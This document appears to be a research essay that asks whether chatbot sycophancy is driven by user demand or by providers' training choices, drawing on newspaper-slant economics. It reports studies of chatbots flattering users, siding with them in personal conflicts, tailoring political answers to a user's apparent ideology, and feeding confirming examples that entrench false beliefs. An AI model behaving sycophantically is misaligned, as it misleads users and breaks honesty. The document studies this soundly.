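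Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models to see how they affect users' learning, health and relationships. The best and worst models were 38.6 points apart on avoiding harmful behaviour, but only 15.9 points apart on showing helpful behaviour. Users notice help more easily than they notice subtle harm, so competition may force companies to match each other on helpfulness but leave them freer to decide how much effort to put into avoiding harm. Because the benchmark covers much more than sycophancy, this is only a hint.

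### Why rivals might resemble each other

The similarity between companies in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey fits a demand-side explanation. If rivals compete for the same users, they should all settle at about the same profit-maximizing level of agreement with those users.

Sycophancy across companies' models fits a supply-side explanation as well as a demand-side one. Companies train their models on much of the same text and use similar forms of preference training. Some developers also train new models on the answers of older ones, as Ai2 did with OLMo 3, which can pass a habit from one company's model to another's. If these shared methods make models agree too readily with users, every company's chatbot will be sycophantic even if users would prefer something else. The newspaper study likewise could not detect a bias that all owners shared.

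The differences between models are easier to interpret than the similarities. User demand alone can't easily explain why no-fault rates range from 30% to 73%, unless the models serve people with very different tastes. The evidence therefore suggests that something common to the whole industry makes chatbots tend to favor their users, while each company's decisions have a large effect on how much they do so.

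### The same chatbot with different users

For the second comparison, *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) used a DeepSeek language model to play five Americans, ranging from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist. Each persona argued about immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The personas never stated their ideology, but their opinions made it easy to guess. Each conversation ended when the persona judged either that it had persuaded the chatbot or that it never would.

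*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the persona's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. This measure depends partly on how demanding the persona is. Personas with a warm tone declared success in 68–98% of conversations, depending on their politics, while confrontational ones did so in 50–89%.

The questions that Bisbee and colleagues used after the arguments are more informative, because every persona asked them in the same words. One was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. The table shows roughly how often each chatbot plainly denied it.

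| Persona | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Over 85% | 75% |
| Most conservative | 60–70% | 65% |

The remaining answers were usually hedged rather than false. A chatbot might mention "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. ChatGPT gave plain denials about 20 percentage points less often to the most conservative persona than to liberal ones. For the same persona, the two chatbots' rates were within about 10 points of each other. On this question, changing the persona affected ChatGPT's answers more than switching between ChatGPT and Grok did.

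The same was true of recommendations. Grok made 95% of its recommendations of right-wing news outlets to the two conservative personas, and 81% of its recommendations of left-wing outlets to the two liberal personas. It made 98% of its recommendations of the left-wing writer Naomi Klein to the progressive activist.

By contrast, when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, both chatbots said no in over 90% of cases for almost every persona. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt their answers where they can hedge without spreading misinformation, and that companies have strong reasons to prevent misinformation about medicine. If so, providers can keep a chatbot's answer consistent across users when they consider the subject important enough.

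The audit probably shows more adaptation than most people would encounter, because the personas expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than real users do, and GPT-4o was known for being agreeable. But the pattern extends beyond two chatbots. Agência FAPESP, the news service of a Brazilian research funder, describes a test in which researchers tried 21 models with no information about the user's politics, then with a left-wing user, then with a right-wing one. All 21 changed their answers, to varying degrees.

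Some of this adaptation has little to do with agreement. Bisbee and colleagues also had the five personas ask for restaurant recommendations, and 39% of ChatGPT's suggestions of health-food restaurants went to the progressive activist. An even split would be 20%. The likely source is a stereotype in the training data. A chatbot that suggests the socialist magazine *Jacobin* to a progressive may likewise be guessing what such a person reads, which many users would consider good service. MIT researchers quoted in Fortune (2025) studied 16 million chatbot answers about elections and found a similar trade-off between responding to the user and staying neutral.

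### What memory adds

When a newspaper's slant matches the views of local readers, the match is evidence of demand, because readers who dislike the slant can stop buying the paper. But when a chatbot matches its user's opinion, the match is the behaviour to be explained. It would be better evidence of demand if the chatbot agreed more with users who like agreement than with users who don't.

Jain and colleagues came close to testing this. They had 38 American college students use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks in place of their usual one. Each student sent 90 messages on average. The researchers then gave the five models the ten Reddit conflicts again, adding either a student's full chat history or a memory profile (a summary of what the chats revealed about the student). The table shows how the no-fault rate changed, in percentage points.

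| Model | Without earlier chats | With chat history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |

Without memory, Gemini found fault more readily than the other models, but with its memory profiles its no-fault rate would rise to about 75%, well above GPT-5.1's. A company's rank can therefore depend on a product feature that most tests leave out.

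The models don't seem to have agreed more because of what they knew about each student. The increase was not significantly linked to the student's gender or politics, or to how accurately the model could describe the student's personality. Conversations that contained nothing about the student also raised the no-fault rate, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize, which came with the memory profile, had more influence than the personal details.

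This looks like an unintended effect of providers' choices. Companies add memory because users like a chatbot that knows them, and that may also increase sycophancy. However, the researchers couldn't access the companies' memory systems, so they built a simple one, and commercial versions may behave differently. They also discarded 38% of the chat histories for Llama because its replies turned into gibberish. GPT-5.1's steady results suggest that a provider can offer memory without adding sycophancy.

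The same study found a different pattern in politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini suggested government policies on subjects such as taxes and abortion, and the students rated how similar the suggestions were to their own views on a 4-point scale. Chat history alone made no significant difference. If the chats gave a model a very accurate picture of a student's politics, the rating rose by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Both increases were smaller than the gap between the models without any chat history, where students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's suggestions 0.58 points closer to their own views than Claude's.

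The user did not always make a larger difference than the choice of model. The user mattered more when Bisbee and colleagues' personas argued openly about elections, but the choice of model mattered more when models had to infer students' politics from everyday chats. In personal advice the two effects were about equal, with differences of up to 43 points between models and up to 45 points from adding a memory profile.

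### Chatbots that carry their makers' views

A chatbot that promotes its maker's opinions to everyone would be the closest counterpart to an owner's slant, like the one Sinclair brought to its new television stations, and Grok is the best-known candidate. In July 2025 the Associated Press reported that the latest version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts on X, his social network, before answering questions about subjects such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said that the model had no opinion of its own, so it looked up what Musk or the company had said to align itself with the company. xAI then changed the model's instructions.

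If that explanation is right, nobody had told Grok to repeat Musk's views. The cause would still be on the provider's side, since users hadn't asked for those views either, but Grok's design would have produced the behavior without its owner intending it.

Tests of Grok's politics give mixed results. PsyPost describes an experiment in which five models, including Grok, judged ten polarizing statements. They agreed on nine, and their answers followed mainstream scientific and journalistic opinion. In another test, which had models make a series of imaginary political decisions, Grok leaned right while seven other models leaned left. In Bisbee and colleagues' audit, Grok recommended conservative outlets, especially Fox News, to a wider range of personas than ChatGPT did. But if anything, it was less likely than ChatGPT to agree with conservatives in an argument. Musk's politics may have shaped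 some of Grok's behaviour, but they haven't made it consistently conservative.

Most other chatbots lean left. According to The Decoder, the *Washington Post* put political questions to six models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%. Even Grok and Arya, a supposedly conservative chatbot from the social network Gab, leaned left more often than not. The owners of these companies probably don't all share the same politics, so shared training data and methods are a more plausible cause. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases, which suggests that a company can largely remove the lean if it chooses to.

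Users' tastes don't seem to explain the lean either. As Harrison (2025) reports for Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that people overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the neutral answers. Gentzkow and Shapiro looked for a similar gap between a newspaper's actual slant and the slant that would sell best. However, trust doesn't necessarily predict use, because users may keep a chatbot they consider biased if it is good at other things.

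Governments can also influence what chatbots say, but a chatbot may repeat a government's position without anyone having intended it. Audits in 2023 found that ChatGPT, although made by an American company, repeated the Chinese government's positions more often in Chinese than in English, probably because of the text available in each language. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) calls for better ways to distinguish bias caused by training data from bias caused by guardrails, the restrictions that developers add. Only bias from guardrails would be clear evidence of a maker's or government's intentions.

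### Pushing a view and agreeing with the user

A chatbot with its own political lean may still be sycophantic, but the two tendencies work against each other. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, treat them as separate quantities. A simple formula shows how they interact:

answer = lean + r × (user's view − lean)

Here r is how far the chatbot moves from its own lean toward the user's view, as a share of the distance between the two. Suppose opinions run from −100 on the left to +100 on the right, and the chatbot's own lean is −20. The table shows its answers to two users.

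| r | Answer to a user at −80 | Answer to a user at +80 | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 0.5 | −50 | +30 | −10 |
| 1 | −80 | +80 | 0 |

The more the chatbot agrees with its users, the less its own lean affects what it tells them. The chatbot in the last row looks neutral on average, but it tells each user exactly what he already thinks.

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, argued in March 2026 that chatbots nudge people away from extremes and towards moderate, expert opinion. Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) summarizes his reasons. Social media companies earn money from attention and can blame their users for false content, whereas AI companies are responsible for errors and their customers usually want facts, often for important business decisions. On this argument, demand should reduce sycophancy,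 because customers who depend on correct answers push providers towards accuracy.

Burn-Murdoch's evidence came from a simulation. James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), describes how it worked. Burn-Murdoch had language models play users, gave half of them opinions taken from survey data, and had them discuss politics with the main chatbots. He placed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on the centre-left and Grok on the centre-right. To estimate a user's opinion after the conversation, he took a weighted average:

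new opinion = 0.8 × user's opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

The two users in the example start 160 points apart. This formula leaves them 128 points apart if r is 0, 144 if r is 0.5 and 160 if r is 1. It can push them further apart only if the chatbot's answers are more extreme than the users' own views. Some movement towards the centre is therefore built into the method, and its size depends on the assumed 20%. Rosen-Birch objects that the study Burn-Murdoch cited for that figure tested chatbots that were instructed to persuade people, unlike ordinary chatbots.

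The formula also omits the possibility that validation itself makes people more extreme, as one-sided facts did in Rathje and colleagues' experiments on political conversations. Still, Burn-Murdoch's conclusion could be right even though chatbots are sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, though mostly on economic decisions and not party politics.

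The effect of slanted answers on users may depend on whether they recognize the slant. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents a theoretical model of an AI adviser designed to value both accuracy and how well off the user feels. The adviser slants its answers towards what the user would like to believe. Users who expect this can correct for the predictable part of the slant, but they still learn less because the answers respond less to the facts. Users who underestimate the slant mistake it for information, and their political preferences begin to distort their beliefs about the facts.

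## Research designs that could separate the two causes for chatbots

Existing studies measure how agreeable chatbots are or which of two or three chatbots people prefer. To separate the two causes, a study would need to measure how agreeable chatbots are and how agreeable users want them to be on the same scale, as Gentzkow and Shapiro did when they compared each newspaper's slant with the slant that would sell best.

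### The newspaper model rewritten for chatbots

Let agreement be the share of a chatbot's considerations that support the user's leaning, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. A chatbot's value to a user on a given topic is then:

value = general appeal − γ × (agreement − ideal point)² + user's own taste

General appeal covers everything else that matters to users in general, such as capability, speed and price. The number γ again measures how much users dislike a mismatch.

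The user mostly picks the chatbot with the highest value, whereas a household in the newspaper model reads every newspaper that it values above zero. Gentzkow and Shapiro could ignore competition because only a handful of their newspapers had a rival in the same city. Chatbots compete for the same users everywhere, so the most profitable level for one provider depends partly on what the others offer. The provider's side of the model leaves this out and uses ideal points alone:

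agreement = constant + response × users' average ideal point + provider effect

The constant is the push that all providers share, and the provider effect is the extra push from one company's aims, methods or errors. A provider that matched its users would have a constant of 0, a response of 1 and no provider effect.

| Term | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Replies from each company's actual product to the same messages, on many topics |
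| Ideal point | Users' reactions to at least three randomly assigned levels of agreement, by topic |
| γ | How many users leave, or use the chatbot less, as agreement moves away from their ideal point |
| General appeal | Capability, price and usage, by topic |
| Response | Agreement and ideal points for several topics or groups of customers of one provider |
| Constant and provider effect | The same figures for several providers |

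Data on agreement are the easiest to get. Conlon and Schwardmann have figures for 54 models on 30 decisions, though not for the finished products. Companies also publish some data. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Sycophantic behaviour appeared in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People may want more agreement on those subjects, or training may do less to prevent it where there are no facts to check. Deciding between these explanations requires data on the users' ideal points.

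### An invented example

Suppose researchers had measured everything in the table for two providers and three topics. The numbers are percentages of considerations that support the user.

| Topic | Users' ideal point | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50 | 52 | 62 |
| Health | 55 | 57 | 62 |
| Relationships | 65 | 67 | 62 |

Between coding and relationships, users' ideal point rises by 15 points. A's level also rises by 15, so its response is 15/15, or 1. B's level doesn't change, so its response is 0/15, or 0:

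A = 2 + 1 × ideal point

B = 62 + 0 × ideal point

A follows demand with a small upward shift. B supplies the same level whatever its users want from each topic.

A researcher who tested only relationship advice would miss this, because A is 2 points from the ideal there and B is 3. In coding, the squared mismatch is 4 for A and 144 for B. If programmers care about agreement, B should lose them to A. If it doesn't, γ is small and B can choose almost any level.

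Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated a single response for all newspapers. A single estimate for both providers here would be 0.5, which matches neither. Each provider needs its own estimate, which requires far more than three topics, because with only three, an error of a few points in one topic could change the result.

Even perfect data would leave room for mistakes. B's flat level could still come from demand if B has to use one level for everything. Suppose 80% of its conversations are about relationships and 20% about coding. The single level with the smallest average squared mismatch is then:

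0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 50 = 62

Chatbot B might have a single level of sycophancy for users who want different levels. Researchers could test this by checking whether that level falls when more programmers start using B.

Something other than demand could also explain A's close match. Developers can test code by running it, so training may reduce unwarranted agreement about code more easily than about marriages, whatever programmers want. Gentzkow and Shapiro dealt with a similar problem by using church attendance as an instrument for a town's politics. An instrument for chatbots would have to change what users want without changing how easily developers can check the answers, and it is hard to think of one.

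### Randomizing agreement in both directions

An experiment can measure ideal points directly if it includes chatbots both less and more agreeable than current ones. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the chatbot at 77% as 0.07 points less useful than the one at 62%. Suppose a third version, at 47%, had scored 0.03 points below the one at 62%. A parabola through the three ratings peaks at 59%, so current chatbots would be about right. If the third version had instead scored 0.03 points above, the peak would be at about 43%, and current chatbots would be much too agreeable. The answer therefore depends on how users rate the less agreeable version, and the experiment would need many participants to detect differences this small.

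In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind on a related trait, "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest in the user. They adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama model to produce five versions, from cold and formal (−1) to very warm (+1), with the ordinary model at or near the middle of the scale. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

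Participants found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most engaging and likeable. Kirk and colleagues also placed other companies' models on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28. A study that took both measurements for agreement would give users' preferred level and providers' actual levels in the same units.

Such an experiment can't show why providers choose the levels of agreement they do. It would also fail if the less agreeable versions were ruder, longer or less accurate, because participants might be reacting to those differences. Volunteers paid to finish a study can't show how many customers would leave. A provider could solve this last problem by randomly assigning its own users to different levels of agreement and following them for several months.

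### Usage data and model updates

Economists have started to estimate demand for language models from usage records. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of price, using data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Better models cost more and attract more use, so a simple comparison makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. This problem would also affect a study of agreement.

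When Demirer and colleagues compared different models on the same day, a 1% higher price went with 0.55% less use. When they compared only companies hosting the same open model at different prices, the figure was about 1.1%. The first comparison understated the effect by half because it didn't hold the model fixed.

A study of agreement could copy this method by comparing apps that run the same model with different instructions about how readily to agree. The apps would then be nearly equal in capability, but they might still differ in design, price or advertising, and people may not have chosen the version they use. Demirer and colleagues note a similar complication, since OpenRouter's software sometimes picks the host for the customer, partly based on price.

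Researchers can also compare usage before and after a model update, which economists call an event study. An early study of this kind, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), found that use of a new model grows quickly and settles within weeks. Some releases mainly take use from existing models, while others mainly bring in new use. Demirer and colleagues report that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took most of their use from older Sonnets, while Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 succeeded without immediately reducing use of other models.

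If a company replaces its old model with a more agreeable one, the new model's usage will jump even if customers are indifferent to the change and nobody has switched from a rival. Better measures of demand for sycophancy are how many people leave the company, how many arrive, and how much those who stay use the chatbot.

An event study assumes that usage would have continued on its earlier path without the update. That is doubtful because rivals release models constantly. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed that February.

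Updates also change several things at once, as OpenAI's did in April and August 2025. Researchers could separate agreement from capability if the two sometimes moved in opposite directions. For example, one update might improve a model's coding and make it more agreeable, while another improves its coding equally but makes it less agreeable. The difference in how users respond would be evidence about agreement. If every more capable model were also more agreeable, no statistical adjustment could separate the two. Changing only the system prompt for a random half of users would avoid the problem.

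### Letting users choose

When users change a chatbot's personality setting, the provider and usually the model stay the same, so these settings are well suited to measuring the level of agreement each user prefers. But most people keep the default. A provider could instead have new users try several levels of agreement and then pick one, with no default. It would need to avoid labels such as "candid" and "supportive", because people may choose the word that sounds more admirable.

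Surveys can estimate how much people would pay for the level of agreement they prefer. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), each participant made six choices between two hypothetical AI plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, how the company handled conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content. A similar survey could show a sample conversation with each plan and vary how much the chatbot agrees with the user. If people accepted a plan that cost $2 more to get the level of agreement they liked, researchers could express γ in dollars. However, people spend hypothetical dollars more freely than real ones, and a sample conversation about someone else's quarrel may appeal to them less than a chatbot that takes their own side.

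Caprini and colleagues planned a test closer to a real purchase, in which participants would say how much they would pay for an AI that best fits the ratings they had given. The researchers also planned to combine users' preferences with separate estimates of how sycophantic leading models are. This would cover both demand and supply, though only for multiple-choice questions.

Choices between rival companies are harder to interpret, since users may prefer one chatbot for its coding and another for its price. Switching can also be hard to detect. In the *Platform Choice* survey, 85.7% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77.4% had used Gemini, so at least 63% must have used both. Someone who moved nearly all her personal conversations from one to the other would still count as a monthly user of both. The chatbot people mainly use is a better measure, and ChatGPT led Gemini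 on it by 58.2% to 25.4%.

Few surveys are large enough to study people who switch chatbots. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 users, found 14 who had made Claude their main chatbot, 11 of them after using ChatGPT. If a chatbot's tendency to agree with them had mattered to one in ten of these switchers, the survey would have included about one such person.

### One company with different customers

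One research design would compare the chatbots that a single company sells to consumers and to businesses, much as one could compare the newspapers that the New York Times Company owned in towns with different politics. Because the provider is the same in both markets, the comparison could show how it responds to demand. If businesses want more accurate advice and less reassurance than consumers do, a company that follows demand should make its business chatbot less agreeable. If the company's own methods determine how agreeable its chatbots are, the two products should be equally agreeable.

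Researchers would have to send identical messages to the consumer and business products, because people ask about different things at work. They would also need to know who wrote the system prompts, since many business customers write their own. Equal levels of sycophancy wouldn't prove that the company ignores demand, because the extra sales from a separate business model may not cover the cost of training it.

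The buyer and the user of a business chatbot are often different people. An employer may pay for accurate answers while employees give a thumbs-up to agreeable ones. If the provider trains on those ratings, the chatbot could end up more agreeable than its paying customers want. Comparing companies whose employees choose their own chatbot with companies where managers choose would help show whose preferences affect how agreeable the chatbot is.

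Demirer and colleagues' data can't be used for the consumer half of this comparison, because the data cover access for developers and businesses and exclude apps such as ChatGPT. In any month, more than half of the firms used only one model, and most of those that used several relied on one for over 90% of their use, but this loyalty may not carry over to consumers.

### From subscriptions to advertising

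Researchers could compare how agreeable a chatbot is before and after its provider switches from subscriptions to advertising. A subscriber pays the same amount for ten messages as for a thousand, but a company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer. The switch therefore changes the provider's incentives while users' tastes stay roughly the same, at least at first. If the chatbot then becomes more agreeable, the company's commercial strategy is a likely cause.

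Suppose a company introduces adverts for free users only. Over the next six months, agreement rises from 62% to 66% for free users and from 62% to 63% for subscribers. With subscribers as the comparison group, the difference-in-differences estimate is 4 − 1, or 3 percentage points.

The estimate would be too low if both groups used the same model, because any change made to please advertisers would reach subscribers too. It would be misleading if the company introduced adverts during a wider effort to increase use, which might have changed the chatbot anyway. Adverts may also drive away the people who most value impartial advice. The remaining free users would then want more agreement on average, and a company that merely followed their tastes would supply it. Researchers should therefore send the same test messages throughout and track the tastes of people who were customers before the change.

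The result would still reflect both causes. Agreement can increase advertising revenue only if it makes people stay longer, so this design shows how much the company's incentives add to sycophancy given users' tastes. It can't show what the company would do if users disliked agreement.

### Changing only the raters

The most direct way to test whether people's tastes shape a chatbot's behaviour is to train the same model twice, changing only the raters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for traits other than sycophancy in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They collected ratings from 1,095 Americans and Germans, who all judged answers from the same set, then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups.

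Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. So changing only the raters can change a model's behaviour. The developers' methods also mattered. With the same raters, training on every rater's judgement reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's judgement.

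An experiment on sycophancy should therefore vary both the raters and the training. In the earlier worked example, if raters pick the agreeable answer 45% of the time instead of 55%, the chatbot sides with its user 10 percentage points less often after mild training (β = 1) but 96 points less often after strong training (β = 0.05). A company that tested new raters with only one training method could badly misjudge how much raters matter in general.

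Comparing groups of raters while keeping everything else equal is difficult. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used a lottery to select a panel of 145 raters that matched the US adult population, and compared training on the panel's ratings with training on everyone's. The smaller panel supplies fewer ratings, and Sana and colleagues point out that the two sets of data can also change a model by different amounts. This would be a serious flaw in a study of sycophancy, because the model that changes more in training may be more sycophantic even if both groups of raters have the same tastes.

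An experiment could randomly assign people to rate either their own conversations or other people's, with the same instructions. The three collections of ratings that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied can't replace this experiment, because they differed in more than who did the rating. Before training any chatbot, researchers could first check for an effect by fitting a reward model to each group's ratings and comparing the gaps between the rewards for agreeing with users and for correcting them. Shapira and colleagues found that this gap predicts whether training will move a model toward agreeing or correcting.

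Replacing the raters also leaves the earlier stages of training unchanged. In the three open models that Yang and colleagues studied, the version just before preference training scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the version after it, on every test. If commercial models are similar, new raters who disliked agreement would have to undo sycophancy the model had already learned. A small effect would then show that the last stage of training has little influence, not that people's tastes are unimportant.

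### Chatbots that change their users' tastes

All of these designs assume that the chatbot does not shape users' ideal points. Gentzkow and Shapiro made a similar assumption about newspapers and their readers. They used church attendance as an instrument to check it for differences between towns, but they had no such instrument for the differences between suburbs that they used to estimate demand. They argued that most differences in people's politics have causes other than the local newspaper. That argument is less convincing for a chatbot that someone consults every day about her own life.

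Kirk and colleagues found that tastes did shift. In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the colder ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown fonder of the cold ones. Yet their sadness at ending the conversations increased over the month, and faster with the warmer versions. Demand for warmth would therefore seem to be falling if measured by enjoyment but rising if measured by attachment.

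Ibrahim and colleagues found signs that people were growing attached to agreement itself. After three weeks, people who used the supportive chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. Those with the supportive chatbot were also nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. The study didn't test whether they wanted more agreement from a chatbot than before.

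A provider could test whether exposure to sycophancy changes users' taste for it by randomly starting new users at different levels of sycophancy and letting them choose their own level a few months later. Suppose people who started at 50% later choose 58% on average, and people who started at 70% choose 66%. A 20-point difference in exposure has then produced an 8-point difference in taste, so tastes move 40% of the way towards the level the provider supplies.

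This would change the conclusion about provider A. A always supplies 2 points more than its users want, so their tastes rise a little, and A raises its level again. If the 40% holds throughout, the process stops when A is 3.3 points above users' original ideal point, because 2 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 3.3. By then their ideal point has risen by 1.3 points. A researcher who started measuring then would still find a gap of 2 and would attribute the other 1.3 points to demand.

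### Private data and shared methods

Providers have the records needed to estimate γ, and they run the experiments that would identify it best. Outside researchers usually see only the results a company chooses to publish. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* includes Microsoft customer data, perhaps because two of the four economists who wrote it work at the company. Independent researchers can still randomize agreement by building their own chat app on an open model, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama. They can measure ideal points that way, but not how many people would cancel a ChatGPT subscription.

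As with newspaper owners, comparing more companies wouldn't reveal a cause that all of them share. If every provider in the invented example behaved like A, every chatbot would be 2 points too agreeable, but researchers would notice only if they had also measured customers' ideal points. They would still miss the excess if they measured those points inaccurately, for example because the people in the experiment wanted 2 points more agreement than real customers do.

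Researchers could also remove a suspected shared cause. For example, they could train two copies of an open model, one on answers written by older models and one on answers written by people, and compare how often each agrees with users. A change in users' tastes could not explain any difference between the two.

The shared cause might also lie in the text used in pretraining. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 model versions from before and after the training that follows pretraining, measuring how far a user's stated opinion shifts each one's answers. Earlier, a research team found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, but the blogger nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce the result with OpenAI's.

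## What each cause would mean for policy

In 1945 the US Supreme Court wrote that right conclusions are more likely to come "out of a multitude of tongues" than from any official selection. The Federal Communications Commission limits media ownership partly in the hope that more owners will mean more viewpoints, which assumes that owners influence slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro quote the Commission as believing this "even without the benefit of conclusive empirical evidence". The Commission had little evidence available, since the two earlier studies that Gentzkow and Shapiro list covered only 10 and 6 newspapers.

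Their own results weakened the case for the rules. If newspapers follow their readers, breaking up Gannett would leave each of its 91 newspapers with the same readers and roughly the same slant. There are other reasons to limit ownership, such as keeping down the price of advertising or, as in Besley and Prat's model, making it expensive for a government to silence the press. Sinclair's effect on its new stations also shows that a determined owner can change coverage, so ownership limits may be worth having as insurance even if they change little in an ordinary year.

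A regulator who wants less sycophancy could also choose a remedy for the wrong cause. Restraining one provider does little if users would push any provider to the same level of agreement, and if the cause is training, educating users won't help much. Aiming for more viewpoints wouldn't help either, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone already expresses as many views as its users hold while giving each user only their own.

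### When people want agreement

If providers make chatbots more agreeable than users want, reducing sycophancy helps users by their own standards. Sycophancy that users like is a harder case, because a company normally does nothing wrong by giving adults what they want. A government therefore needs a further reason to interfere.

One possible reason for officials to intervene even when users want flattery is that the flattery may harm those users later. A woman who is thinking of leaving a secure job may enjoy being told she is brave, then regret that nobody asked about her savings. But people often accept later harm for present comfort, and officials are badly placed to decide which of her preferences should count. The case for intervening is stronger if she would have chosen a franker adviser in advance.

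Sycophancy may also harm people other than the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people a chatbot supported were less willing to apologize than people it blamed. A sister who never gets her apology didn't choose the chatbot, so the user's choice doesn't justify the harm to her. Friends take our side too, and nobody proposes to regulate them. The main difference is that one decision about training a chatbot can affect millions of quarrels.

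Intervention is least paternalistic when users mistake agreement for accuracy. These users want good advice, and correcting the mistake helps them get it.

But agreeable advice also has benefits. Someone who has just lost a parent may need comfort before she can use a list of the arrangements she has forgotten, and blunt advice doesn't help a person who stops listening. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was mildly sycophantic and still reduced its users' errors, so a rule that drove people away from such chatbots could leave them worse informed. Rules about tone would also give officials a say in private conversations. How much weight these objections deserve depends on how much harm sycophancy does.

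### Evidence of harm

Sycophancy can mislead people who reason well and don't want flattery. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a rule that the numbers 2-4-6 follow. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that rise by two. Participants told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, saw a new sequence, and guessed again. They did this twice. The researchers varied how the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, chose the new sequences.

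| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 did about as badly as the version that confirmed every guess. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. Their confidence also fell sharply, as it should have for the 70% who still had the wrong answer.

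To see why confirming examples mislead, suppose a user thinks the narrow rule and the true, broader rule are equally likely. Suppose also that one in ten sequences of even numbers rises by two. He suggests the narrow rule, and the chatbot shows him 8-10-12. If he assumes the chatbot picked this sequence at random from those that fit the rule, the sequence is ten times more likely under the narrow rule, so his confidence in that rule rises from 50% to 91%. A second such sequence raises it to 99%. His reasoning is sound except for the assumption that the examples were picked at random, when the chatbot chose them to fit his suggestion.

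Batista and Griffiths prove that the examples do not bring the average belief of many such users any closer to the truth. In this case, users who suggest the narrow rule become sure of it, most users who suggest the broad rule become sure of that one, and the average belief stays at 50%.

Nobody trying to solve a puzzle wants examples that hide the answer, so this is good evidence that people can receive unhelpful agreement without wanting it. GPT-5.1 may have given these examples because it was trained to please users, but Batista and Griffiths point out that it may also have treated each guess as a request for supporting examples. The task took about five minutes and the stakes were low, so the effect on firmly held beliefs could be smaller or larger.

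The researchers also tested a version instructed to make users feel intelligent and correct. With this version, 11.8% of participants found the rule, twice as many as with the ordinary chatbot, though the difference could be due to chance. The harm seems to have come from the choice of examples rather than the compliments, so a ban on flattery alone might not have helped these participants.

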